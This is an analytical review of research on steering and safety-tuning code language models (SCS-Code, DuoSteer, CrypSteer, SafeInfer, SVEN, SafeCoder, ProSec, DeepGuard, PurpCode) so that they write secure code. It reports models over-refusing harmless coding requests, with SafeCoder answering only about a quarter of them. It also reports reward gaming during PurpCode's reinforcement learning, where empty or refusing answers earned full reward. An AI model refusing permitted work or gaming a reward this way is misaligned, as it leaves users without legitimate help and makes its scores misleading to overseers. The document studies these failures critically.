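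Most of the extra computation goes into generating the candidates. Twenty programs take roughly 20 times as much computation as one, although a developer can generate them in parallel, and a model with 7 billion weights then has to process them all. Yu and colleagues call their scorer fast relative to detectors that run external analysis tools, not relative to ordinary generation. Ranking did not harm ordinary programming performance, as pass@1 rose by one to two percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

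### Adding a direction to the activations

Llama 3.1 8B passes each token through 32 layers in turn. After each layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for that token, called activations. Activation steering adds another list of the same length, called a direction, to these activations while the model generates.

Wendlinger and colleagues, whose tests of constrained decoding appeared earlier, developed a steering method named SCS-Code. It calculates the direction as a difference between two averages and adds it at one layer:

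$$v=\mu(D_+)-\mu(D_-),\qquad a_l \leftarrow a_l+\alpha v$$

Here $\mu(D_+)$ is the average activation for secure examples, $\mu(D_-)$ is the average for vulnerable ones, $a_l$ is the activations at layer $l$, and α sets the strength. If a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (1.0, 0.2) for secure code and (0.4, 0.5) for vulnerable code, the direction would be the difference, (0.6, −0.3). With α = 1, adding it to activations of (0.5, 0.4) would give (1.1, 0.1).

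To obtain the averages, Wendlinger and colleagues showed the model a secure and a vulnerable version of the same snippet, marked A and B, and asked it to choose. They then supplied each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the answer letter. The secure version was A about half the time, so a preference for either letter would cancel out. Using more than fifty pairs barely changed the direction.

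They picked the layer where adding the direction changed the most answers to this question, which was layer 12 or 13 for most models and layer 15 for StarCoder2. Adding it at early or late layers had little effect. They used a direction made from Python examples for every language in the tests.

These are the joint scores on CodeGuard+ with one attempt. In the last column, the software subtracts the direction instead of adding it.

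| Model | Original | Steered | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% |

Steering improved every model by one to eight points. Adding random directions of the same length left Llama 3.1 at 49.0%, so the gain depends on which direction the software adds. If the direction carries information about security, reversing it should make the code worse. Reversing it lowered the joint score by three to seven points for Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and StarCoder2 and by about one point for Llama 2, but did not lower it for Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama.

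With steering, four models gained one to three points on CWEval. Steering did slightly better than constrained decoding on the two models tested with both methods there, but constrained decoding did better on CodeGuard+. Steering doesn't need a rule for each task and adds almost no computation.

Tripling the normal steering strength raised Llama 3.1's security rate to 67%, but fewer programs worked, so its joint score fell just below that of the unsteered model.

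### Separate directions for security and correctness

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tried to avoid this loss with DuoSteer, which adds one direction for security and another for correctness. They sampled Python programs from Llama 3.1 8B and used CodeQL to label them as secure or vulnerable, which gave 9,342 contrasting pairs covering five types of flaw. In 4,260 of the pairs, both programs answered the same ordinary prompt, and they used only these pairs to build the security directions. In the rest, the vulnerable program came from a prompt that asked for a flaw, and they used those pairs only to find where in the network to steer.

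DuoSteer acts on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. To find the important ones, Yan and Yao trained simple classifiers to identify heads whose outputs distinguish secure from vulnerable code. They also switched off heads one at a time to see which ones affected the model's preference for the secure program.

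The two rankings were unrelated. Among the 256 heads the classifiers rated highest, the most influential head for each flaw type came no higher than about 64th. A head can therefore carry information about a flaw without much effect on what the model writes. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in a web page, steering the influential heads cut the vulnerability rate by 37 percentage points, compared with two points for the heads chosen by the classifiers.

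For the correctness direction, Yan and Yao used about 400 pairs per flaw type in which both programs were secure but only one worked. DuoSteer then changes the output $z$ of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$:

$$z_t^{(\ell,j)} \leftarrow z_t^{(\ell,j)}+\alpha_s\frac{v_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell,j)}}{\sigma^{(\ell,j)}}\mathbb{1}_{[(\ell,j)\in H_{\text{safe}}]}+\alpha_c\frac{v_{\text{correct}}^{(\ell,j)}}{\sigma^{(\ell,j)}}\mathbb{1}_{[(\ell,j)\in H_{\text{correct}}]}$$

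The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the head belongs to the chosen set and 0 otherwise. Dividing by σ, the usual spread of the head's output, puts all heads on a common scale. The strengths $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are separate, and a head in both sets receives both directions.

Yan and Yao tested DuoSteer on 274 tasks from the SecCodePLT benchmark. They used CodeQL to check for the flaw and GPT-4.1 to judge whether the program worked as required.

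| Flaw type | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Improper certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

The abstract reports that the vulnerability rate fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points and correctness rose by 7.5 points. The table gives an average reduction in the vulnerability rate of 26.1 points. The average is 26.9 only if the increase for certificate checks is counted as a decrease.

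Nearly all of the average reduction also comes from cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from stored data that an attacker may have altered). For path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, DuoSteer made the code less correct and hardly any more secure.

Yan and Yao used the test tasks to choose the strengths and the number of heads for these results, so they repeated the experiment with settings chosen on separate data. They calculated a combined score by multiplying the correctness rate by the share of secure programs. Unlike the joint score used elsewhere, this does not check that the same program is both correct and secure. The combined score still improved for four of the five flaw types, but the gain for code injection shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9.

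The decoding method made a bigger difference. For unsafe deserialization, the combined score with DuoSteer was 94% under greedy decoding but 40% when the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, still about 30 points above the unsteered model. On a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer reduced the average vulnerability rate from 27% to 14%, about half the percentage-point reduction for Llama.

### Does a direction represent security?

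A direction that separates secure from vulnerable examples might capture something general about security, or only a habit that the secure examples share, such as calling a particular safe function. Testing it on flaws missing from the examples would help distinguish these possibilities, but DuoSteer has a separate direction for each flaw type, and Yan and Yao tested each one on that same type.

Yan and Yao's analysis suggests that familiar patterns explain at least part of the effect. Steering worked best where the fixes in the training pairs resembled each other. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the secure program replaced a dangerous function with a safer one, while 64% of the path traversal pairs had no clear common type of fix. They also found larger effects where more of the pairs involved restructured code rather than a single edit, and they argue that averaging over such pairs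 leaves a more abstract signal. Both relationships are tentative because they are based on only five flaw types.

They also compared steering to prompting the model with a list of likely flaws. When the prompt led the model to write a secure program, the activations at the most influential head moved almost at right angles to the security direction. The model can evidently write secure code through changes that this direction does not capture.

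Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, tested transfer directly for misuse of cryptographic libraries. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten kinds of misuse, such as a fixed encryption key or an outdated hash function. The two programs in each pair differed only in whether they contained the misuse. Lu and colleagues call the difference between a model's activations on the two programs a repair vector.

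Repair vectors for the same misuse in different languages were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.61 and 0.69 depending on the model (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). For different misuses in the same language, the average was only 0.10 to 0.13. Most of a repair vector therefore seems specific to one kind of mistake, though vectors for different mistakes overlap slightly.

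CrypSteer, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, tries to extract the shared part. It scales all the repair vectors to the same length, so that large ones do not dominate, and looks for a single axis that agrees with as many kinds of repair as possible. During generation, it adds this direction $v$ to the activations $h_t$ at one layer:

$$h_t' = h_t+\alpha\sigma v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and σ is the spread of the model's activations across all the programs. To choose the layer, Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on some misuses or languages and tested them on the others. The best layers were in the middle or somewhat later, from 11 to 18 in models with 27 to 32 layers.

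With α = 1, the security rate rose by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across five models. Leaving the tested misuse out of the data used to find the direction reduced the gains only slightly, to between 3.9 and 13.2 points. Leaving out the tested language as well gave gains of 4.5 to 13.4 points. Reversing the direction lowered every model's security rate by 11 to 29 points.

The shared direction did better than a specialised one in one case, the choice of random-number generator. A direction made only from examples of that misuse lowered the security rate in all five models, whereas CrypSteer raised it.

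This is the best evidence here that a direction can capture more than one familiar fix. But all the unseen flaws were cryptographic. Three of the ten repairs replace a fixed key, salt or initialisation vector with a random one, so leaving one of these out still leaves two very similar examples. Lu and colleagues also chose the layer and the strength using the full data, including the misuses they later left out.

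Lu and colleagues judged whether the programs worked by checking that each one compiled and connected the required operations properly, but they did not run functional tests. The share of programs that were secure and passed these checks rose by 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points.

The three methods differ in how far their authors tested them beyond the examples.

| | SCS-Code | DuoSteer | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
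| Where it acts | One layer, usually 12 or 13 | Selected attention heads | One layer, from 11 to 18 |
| Directions per model | One | Two for each flaw type | One |
| Languages of the examples | Python | Python | Java, TypeScript, C#, Python |
| Test of transfer | Other languages and benchmarks | None to other flaw types | Misuses and languages left out |

SCS-Code clearly transfers between languages. It is less clear whether it transfers to unseen types of flaw, because Wendlinger and colleagues kept the test programs out of the examples but did not separate the types of flaw. When they steered Llama 3.1 at triple strength and asked for advice on planning an event, the model put more emphasis on choosing a safe location and complying with regulations. This is a single answer, but it suggests that the steering direction may include a general tendency towards caution as well as knowledge of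 secure code.

Lu and colleagues also rebuilt the SCS-Code direction from their own program pairs. CrypSteer had a higher security rate on all five models, although SCS-Code did slightly better on Llama when the programs also had to pass the structural checks. Both directions used the layer and strength Lu and colleagues chose, so SCS-Code might do better with its own settings.

### Steering against harmful requests

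Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEINFER*, combined steering with a change to the token probabilities, to protect against harmful requests in general. They gave the model examples of harmful questions with safe answers and averaged the outputs of influential attention heads. The sum of these averages, SV, becomes the steering vector, which the software adds to the model's values at one layer:

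$$h_l' = h_l+\gamma\,\mathrm{SV}$$

In the second stage, the software compares the steered model's token probabilities with those of a model that tends to give harmful answers. It takes the higher of the two probabilities for each token, rescales the results and subtracts a fraction of each from the steered model's probability for that token.

Banerjee and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together. These are some of the harmful-response rates:

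| Model and test set | No defence | Steering only | Token stage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2, TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral, HEx-PHI | 59.1% | 49.1% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Mistral, HarmEval | 35.1% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 29.1% |

Most of the protection comes from the token stage. Steering alone halved Llama 2's compliance rate on HEx-PHI, but it increased compliance in two of these four cases. The rates are hard to compare with those from other papers. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 complied with 2% of HEx-PHI requests without a defence, compared with 49% here.

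There is also little evidence that the steering vector represents safety. SCS-Code subtracts vulnerable examples from secure ones, which removes much of what they have in common. SafeInfer only averages over safe demonstrations, so its vector may also reflect their format or subject matter. The increases in harmful answers with steering alone suggest that the vector contains more than a tendency to refuse.

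Banerjee and colleagues wrote HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions in 11 categories. Malware is one of the categories, but they report results averaged over all 11, so the effect on requests for malicious code is unknown. The earlier attempt to make Codestral-Mamba refuse by steering failed, which is a reason for caution.

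## How does safety tuning change what a code model writes?

The safety-tuning methods in this section differ mainly in what they train on, from old security fixes to the model's own mistakes and written rules. SVEN, SafeCoder, ProSec and DeepGuard address only vulnerable code. PurpCode also trains the model to refuse requests for malicious code.

### SVEN: vulnerable functions and their fixes

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which uses prefix tuning. This method freezes the model's weights and trains only a short prefix of vectors that influences every token after it. CoSec later trained its expert on pairs from SVEN.

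He and Vechev took their training data from three existing collections of security fixes, which they checked by hand because many entries were mislabelled. One entry labelled as a path traversal fix only renamed a directory, and was included because the programmer's note contained words such as "path" and "fix". They kept 803 pairs of functions and used about 90% for training. A prefix trained on all 15,207 pairs from the original collections produced less secure code and fewer working programs.

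Two parts of SVEN's loss are the ones that CoSec's expert later used, one for the tokens that a fix changed and one for the rest. SVEN also trains a second prefix, on the vulnerable versions, and adds a term that pushes the two prefixes apart. For a fixed function, this term is

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\sum_t m_t\log\frac{P_{\text{sec}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{sec}}(x_t)+P_{\text{vul}}(x_t)}$$

$P_{\text{sec}}$ and $P_{\text{vul}}$ are the probabilities of token $x_t$ with the secure and the vulnerable prefix, and $m_t$ marks the changed tokens, as in CoSec's loss. If the secure prefix gives the question mark in the database query a probability of 0.47 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.40, the loss on that token is 0.62. If the vulnerable prefix's probability falls to 0.10, the loss falls to 0.19. A developer who wants safer code uses only the secure prefix.

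One test prompt asks for code that returns an item from a list of three if the user's index is within bounds. CodeGen-2.7B often checked only the upper limit, while with the prefix it almost always checked both:

```c
if (i < 3) return id_sequence[i];             // without the prefix
if (i < 3 && i >= 0) return id_sequence[i];   // with the prefix
```

Across 18 such scenarios, the prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The security rates of the smaller and larger CodeGen models also rose from around 60% to more than 85%. Adding a plain comment that the code is secure had no such effect, so the gain came from the trained vectors.

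The improvement carried over only partly to flaws outside the training data. On four other CWE types, the security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1%, but on a further 13 it rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. Correctness fell modestly, with CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 on HumanEval dropping from 14.0% to 11.7%, a loss of about one in six correct answers. When Fu and colleagues later counted only programs that were both correct and secure, SVEN's lead over the original model was about three percentage points.

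### SafeCoder: security fixes mixed into instruction tuning

SVEN was built for models that complete code. Most people now use models that follow instructions, which must also answer ordinary questions. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, tried applying SVEN's training to models that had already been instruction-tuned. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model preserved correctness but reduced the security gain, and a weaker one did the opposite.

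SafeCoder trains a model to follow instructions and write secure code in a single training run. It mixes security fixes with ordinary instructions and good responses, and chooses the loss according to where each example came from. Ordinary examples get the standard next-token loss. Each security example consists of an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program that does the same job. In one such example, the two programs differ only in the length of an encryption key, which is 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the vulnerable one.

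For the secure program, SafeCoder applies the standard loss, but only to the tokens that differ. For the vulnerable program, it adds an "unlikelihood" loss:

$$L_{\text{vul}}=-\sum_t m_t\log\bigl(1-P(x_t)\bigr)$$

This loss is large when the model gives an insecure token a high probability. For the quotation mark in the database example, the loss would be 0.67 at a probability of 0.49 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.10. Unlike SVEN's contrastive term, this loss does not require a second, insecure version of the model.

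The examples were hard to find. From 145 million changes to public GitHub projects, He and colleagues used keywords and size limits to select 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of the projects and confirmed a security fix in 1,211 cases. After removing some examples of two over-represented flaws and cleaning the rest, they had 465 pairs, to which they added SVEN's 803. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each new pair that described the program's purpose without mentioning security.

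The table compares models that had ordinary instruction tuning with models that had SafeCoder's mixture.

| Model | Security rate | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 20.4% → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% → 93.0% | 30.7% → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% → 90.9% | 48.3% → 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% → 89.2% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
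| Mistral 7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

The security rate rose by 21 to 30 percentage points, while pass@1 fell by one to three. Both new losses helped. Without the unlikelihood loss, the security rate was 5 points lower for StarCoder-1B and 12 points lower for Phi-2. Training on every token of each program, instead of only the tokens that differed, lowered the security rate by 11 to 12 points.

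These tests favour SafeCoder because CodeQL both selected the training examples and judged the results, and because the test scenarios covered the same CWE types as the training data. When four models were tested on other CWE types, SafeCoder raised Mistral's security rate from 57.7% to 67.4%, lowered StarCoder-1B's from 61.4% to 57.4%, and hardly changed the other two. He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly to new types of flaw. They also note that it does not address models that have already had instruction tuning, which matters for a later comparison with PurpCode.

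### ProSec: the model's own mistakes and repairs

Public code contains few usable security fixes, partly because programmers avoid many mistakes before they save their work. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses language models to generate the training data. The method applies to a model that has finished its other training, so the developer does not have to repeat the instruction tuning.

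The process starts with ordinary programming tasks and a list of CWE types. A general language model rewrites each task so that a particular flaw could easily occur, for example by turning a text-printing task into one that displays a visitor's text on a web page. The target model answers the new tasks, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable programs. The software then gives the target model its own program with the analyser's warning, prompts it to fix the flaw, and keeps the repairs that pass the analyser. Xu and colleagues found that a model can often repair a flaw when it is pointed out, even if it makes the same mistake when given only the task.

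ProSec makes a preference pair from each vulnerable program and its repair, with the repair as the better answer. Training on these pairs alone could teach the model to use a security function where it does not belong. For instance, a function that neutralises web code would corrupt text meant for a command line. ProSec therefore adds pairs for the original, ordinary task, in which the model's normal program is the better answer and the repaired program from the security task is the worse one.

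For both kinds of pair, ProSec uses an existing loss called SimPO:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, π gives the model's probability for an answer to the task, and |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a long program from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, and γ sets the target margin between them.

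Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5. If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 for the repair and −0.5 for the vulnerable program, the loss is 1.10. If training changes these averages to −0.4 and −0.9, the loss falls to 0.47.

Xu and colleagues tested for vulnerable code with 694 prompts from Meta's PurpleLlama collection. To compare the data fairly, they also ran the same kind of preference training on SafeCoder's dataset.

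| Model | Original | SafeCoder's data | ProSec's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% vulnerable | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% vulnerable | 40.3% | 26.0% |

The 25% to 35% improvement claimed in the abstract is the relative difference between the last two columns. Having more data explains only part of ProSec's advantage. On a sample of the prompts, 40.8% of the programs Phi-3-mini wrote before this training were vulnerable, compared with 33.1% after training on SafeCoder's data and 28.9% after training on an equally large part of ProSec's. The models also wrote working programs more often after training. Average pass@1 on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose from 32.4% to 34.2% for Phi-3-mini and from 24.9% to 29.0% for CodeLlama.

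A security score can be misleading on its own. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the pairs for ordinary tasks. The share of vulnerable programs fell to about 6%, far below the main result, but the model solved only 15% of ordinary programming problems, compared with 43% before training. When they kept 70% of the pairs, 26% of programs were vulnerable and the model solved 45% of the problems.

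The same kind of analyser selected the training pairs and judged the results, so ProSec may have learned that analyser's rules in particular. A developer could also use an analyser directly. Giving Phi-3-mini up to five chances to revise each flagged program left 26.3% vulnerable, close to ProSec's 25.0% in the same test, and ten chances left 19.4%. ProSec's advantage is speed, since the trained model needs only one attempt.

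### DeepGuard: security signals from several layers

SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec all train on the model's token probabilities, which come from its last layer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, argue that this layer is a poor source of security information because it specialises in predicting the next token. They trained simple classifiers to recognise vulnerable code from the activations at each layer. In four of five models, the signal was strongest before the last layer. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 at layer 9 to 0.33 at the last layer in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but did not fall in the 7B version.

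DeepGuard combines the activations from the last four layers, using weights that depend on the token. A small added network, the analyser, reads the result and gives every token a security score between 0 and 1. Training uses SVEN's pairs of functions and a loss that compares the average scores of the two versions:

$$L_{\text{sec}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \Delta-(\bar s_{\text{sec}}-\bar s_{\text{vul}})\bigr)$$

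The loss is zero once the secure version's average score, $\bar s_{\text{sec}}$, exceeds the vulnerable version's by at least the margin Δ. With a margin of 0.5, a secure score of 0.7 and a vulnerable score of 0.6 give a loss of 0.4, while scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of zero. DeepGuard trains a LoRA adapter together with the analyser, and adds a next-token loss on secure code and a penalty for departing from the original model.

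DeepGuard's design does not quite follow from the classifier results. It uses the last four layers, but in all four models where the signal weakened, the signal peaked before those layers, and in three of them it peaked in the first 40% of the network. Using four layers does work better than using one, with a joint score of 80.7% compared with 73.8% on Seed-Coder-8B.

DeepGuard also changes decoding. During training, the software keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, which rises when the token appears in secure programs and falls when it appears in vulnerable ones. Before generation, the analyser scores the prompt, and the software adds a fixed adjustment to the token scores:

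$$z'=z+(1-\bar s_{\text{prompt}})\,\frac{T}{\max|T|}$$

Here $z$ are the model's scores, $T$ the ratings and $\bar s_{\text{prompt}}$ the prompt's average security score. If that average is 0.4 and the largest rating is 1, the score of a token rated −1 drops by 0.6 at every step, even where the token would be harmless. In one example, this made the model less likely to write the `f` that begins a Python f-string. The f-string would have inserted a user's text into a system command.

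Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on the CodeGuard+ tasks for the CWE types in the training data. These are the joint scores with one attempt:

| Model | Original | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
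| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 63.8% | 80.7% |

DeepGuard improved every model, but constrained decoding did better on both DeepSeek models. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.9% over SVEN, or about eight percentage points.

It is unclear how much of this comes from safety tuning. When Huang and colleagues kept the tuned weights but switched off the adjustment to the token scores, Seed-Coder-8B's joint score fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, just below the original model's 61.8%. The share of its working programs that were secure also returned to the original level, so the tuned weights alone brought no security gain on this model. Training still mattered because it produced the ratings and the analyser. With random ratings, the joint score was only 61.1%. Huang and colleagues report this test for only one model, so the tuned weights may contribute more on the others.

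The adjustment also makes the model worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder-8B solved 77.4% of problems originally, 79.6% with the tuned weights alone and 72.1% with the adjustment as well. Huang and colleagues suggest turning the adjustment off when correctness matters more, but on Seed-Coder-8B that would also remove the protection.

### PurpCode: learning written rules

All these methods leave the model to infer the rule behind each example. Liu and colleagues argue that it should learn the rules explicitly, because secure programming involves hundreds of them and examples can't cover every situation. Their method, PurpCode, which won the defenders' prize in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge in 2025, trains a model to write a safety analysis before it answers. It adapts OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written safety policies and then trains it to apply them.

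In the first stage, rule learning, the model receives a request together with three kinds of guidance:

- steps for working out what the user wants and whether a safe answer is possible,
- a policy listing what the answer may and may not contain, with vulnerable code and help with attacks on the forbidden side,
- the rules for flaws that are likely in this particular program, with good and bad examples.

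The last kind of guidance covers only the relevant CWE entries, because including the whole catalogue would be impractical. For a request to load a YAML file, the analysis should include improper input validation (CWE-20) and the use of `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`, which can be unsafe with untrusted data.

The model writes eight responses to each request. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser looks for flaws in the code, test cases check whether it works, and a language model judges whether an answer helps with an attack or wrongly turns down a harmless question. If any responses pass these checks, the software keeps one that passes for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples include a short reminder of the general policy but omit the detailed rules for the request, so the model has to learn to recall those rules itself.

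This stage used about 32,000 requests, of which 12,000 concerned vulnerable code and 8,000 concerned malicious activity. The other 12,000 were ordinary programming problems and security questions, which help keep the model useful.

### PurpCode: practice with rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. This stage uses about 143,000 requests of the same four kinds. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes every check that applies to the request and 0 otherwise. Depending on the request, passing means writing secure code, writing code that works, refusing to help with an attack, or answering a legitimate question.

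On the secure-coding tasks, this scheme led to the empty answers mentioned earlier, because an answer without code earned the full reward. Liu and colleagues therefore lowered the reward for a refusal without code to 0.8, while secure code still earns 1 and vulnerable code 0. A refusal still earns some reward because some of these requests explicitly ask for insecure code, and because refusing is better than writing a vulnerable program.

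A difference of 0.2 may seem too small to matter, but the training algorithm, GRPO, enlarges it. GRPO generates several answers to the same request and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers more likely if their advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The example below assumes a group of four answers, three of which are refusals.

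| Answer | Plain reward | Advantage | PurpCode's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three refusals | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.58 |
| The secure program | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |

The plain reward gives all four answers the same score, so the model learns nothing from them and refuses as often as before. PurpCode's reward gives the secure program clearly the highest score, so refusals become less likely.

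Under the same formula, if the group contains one refusal and three vulnerable programs, the refusal's advantage is +1.73 whether it earns 0.8 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The lower reward therefore discourages refusals only if the model sometimes finds a secure solution. This may be one reason why rule learning has to come first. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone was ineffective, which they attribute to the untrained model's inability to produce good safety reasoning.

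Often every answer in a group earns the same reward, because some requests are very easy and others very hard. PurpCode uses each batch to estimate how many requests will be informative and adjusts the size of the next batch accordingly. This made training 12% faster than an existing method that repeatedly draws and discards requests.

### Secure answers and working programs

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Each model gave one answer per prompt. Higher is better in every row.

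| Test | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerable code* | | | | | |
| CodeLMSec: secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval: secure | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python: works and is secure | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| *Malicious activity* | | | | | |
| CyberSecEval MITRE: safe response | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
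| *Legitimate requests* | | | | | |
| CyberSecEval FRR: answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| XSCode: answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| XSTest: answered | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| *Ordinary programming* | | | | | |
| HumanEval+: pass@1 | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

PurpCode's results on vulnerable code depend greatly on the test. On CodeLMSec, which relies on CodeQL and does not check whether the program works, the share of secure answers rose by 59 percentage points. On CWEval, which runs each program to test both function and security, the joint score rose by four percentage points.

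SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, almost the same as PurpCode, but its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. Its HumanEval+ score also fell by 31 points, so many of its programs probably contained no recognised flaw but did not work correctly.

PurpCode's gap needs a different explanation because its HumanEval+ score rose slightly, although its score on MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, fell from 68.5% to 66.4%. The gap may be partly due to the small size of CWEval. All the CWEval scores in this comparison are multiples of 4%, which would fit a set of 25 tasks. If so, the rise from 48% to 52% and ProSec's lead over PurpCode are each a single task, and a set that small cannot distinguish a modest improvement from none. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-32B, the CWEval score rose from 40% to 48%, or two tasks, while the share of secure answers on CodeLMSec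 rose from 29.2% to 94.8%. The results for both models therefore suggest some gain in code that is both secure and correct, but far less than the CodeLMSec results suggest.

PurpCode used CodeGuru in training, whereas CodeLMSec checks code with CodeQL, so the gain on CodeLMSec did not come simply from learning to pass the analyser used in the test. The training covered only Python, yet the larger model's security rate on CyberSecEval rose in all eight languages tested, including from 56% to 66% in C and from 49% to 83% in Java. However, the CyberSecEval results were measured with CodeGuru, the same analyser used in training, and they do not show whether the programs worked.

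Most of the improvement on CodeLMSec came from reinforcement learning. Rule learning alone raised the 14B model's score from 39.6% to 54.7%, so it evidently wasn't enough to make the model apply the rules reliably. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 98.4%.

### Legitimate and malicious requests

PurpCode and SafeCoder differ most in how often they answer legitimate requests. On CyberSecEval FRR, a set of 750 harmless requests for code that might look like part of an attack, PurpCode answered 97.9% and SafeCoder 26.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder's security largely depends on over-refusal.

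Some of these failures may reflect worse instruction following rather than refusals. SafeCoder's security examples are all pairs of programs and include no refusals, and the judge also counted irrelevant and unsafe answers as failures. The large fall on HumanEval+ fits this explanation, although the model still handled 97.6% of a set of basic security conversations appropriately.

The comparison also applied SafeCoder to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, a case that He and colleagues had said it does not address. In He and colleagues' own tests, pass@1 on HumanEval fell by at most three points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that SafeCoder can damage a finished chat model, but weaker evidence about how it performs when used as intended. In DeepGuard's tests, all five models likewise produced fewer working programs with SafeCoder. ProSec was tested more fairly because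 it was designed for finished models and its first author helped Liu and colleagues set it up.

PurpCode needs its second stage, reinforcement learning, to answer legitimate requests at a high rate. With the 32B model, rule learning lowered the share of FRR requests answered from 84.4% to 62.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 92.7%. A model that has just learned a list of prohibitions may apply them too widely until it is also rewarded for answering harmless questions.

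The MITRE test measures malicious activity with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The judge counts explanations as well as code, so the score does not measure malicious code alone. With PurpCode, the 14B model's share of safe responses fell from 99.1% to 96.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness and call the test saturated, meaning that models already score too close to 100% for it to show much improvement.

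Saturation explains why PurpCode could not do much better than the original model, but not why it did worse. Unsafe answers rose from about 9 to 38 in 1,000, more than chance variation in the answers would normally produce. The outcome may still vary from one training run to another. The same 14B model scored 99.2% when Liu and colleagues trained it with the alternative method of selecting requests, and the 32B model improved from 98.0% to 99.2%. On a separate set of conversations designed by rival university teams to make an earlier PurpCode model misbehave, the 14B model's safe responses rose from 96.1% to 96.8%.

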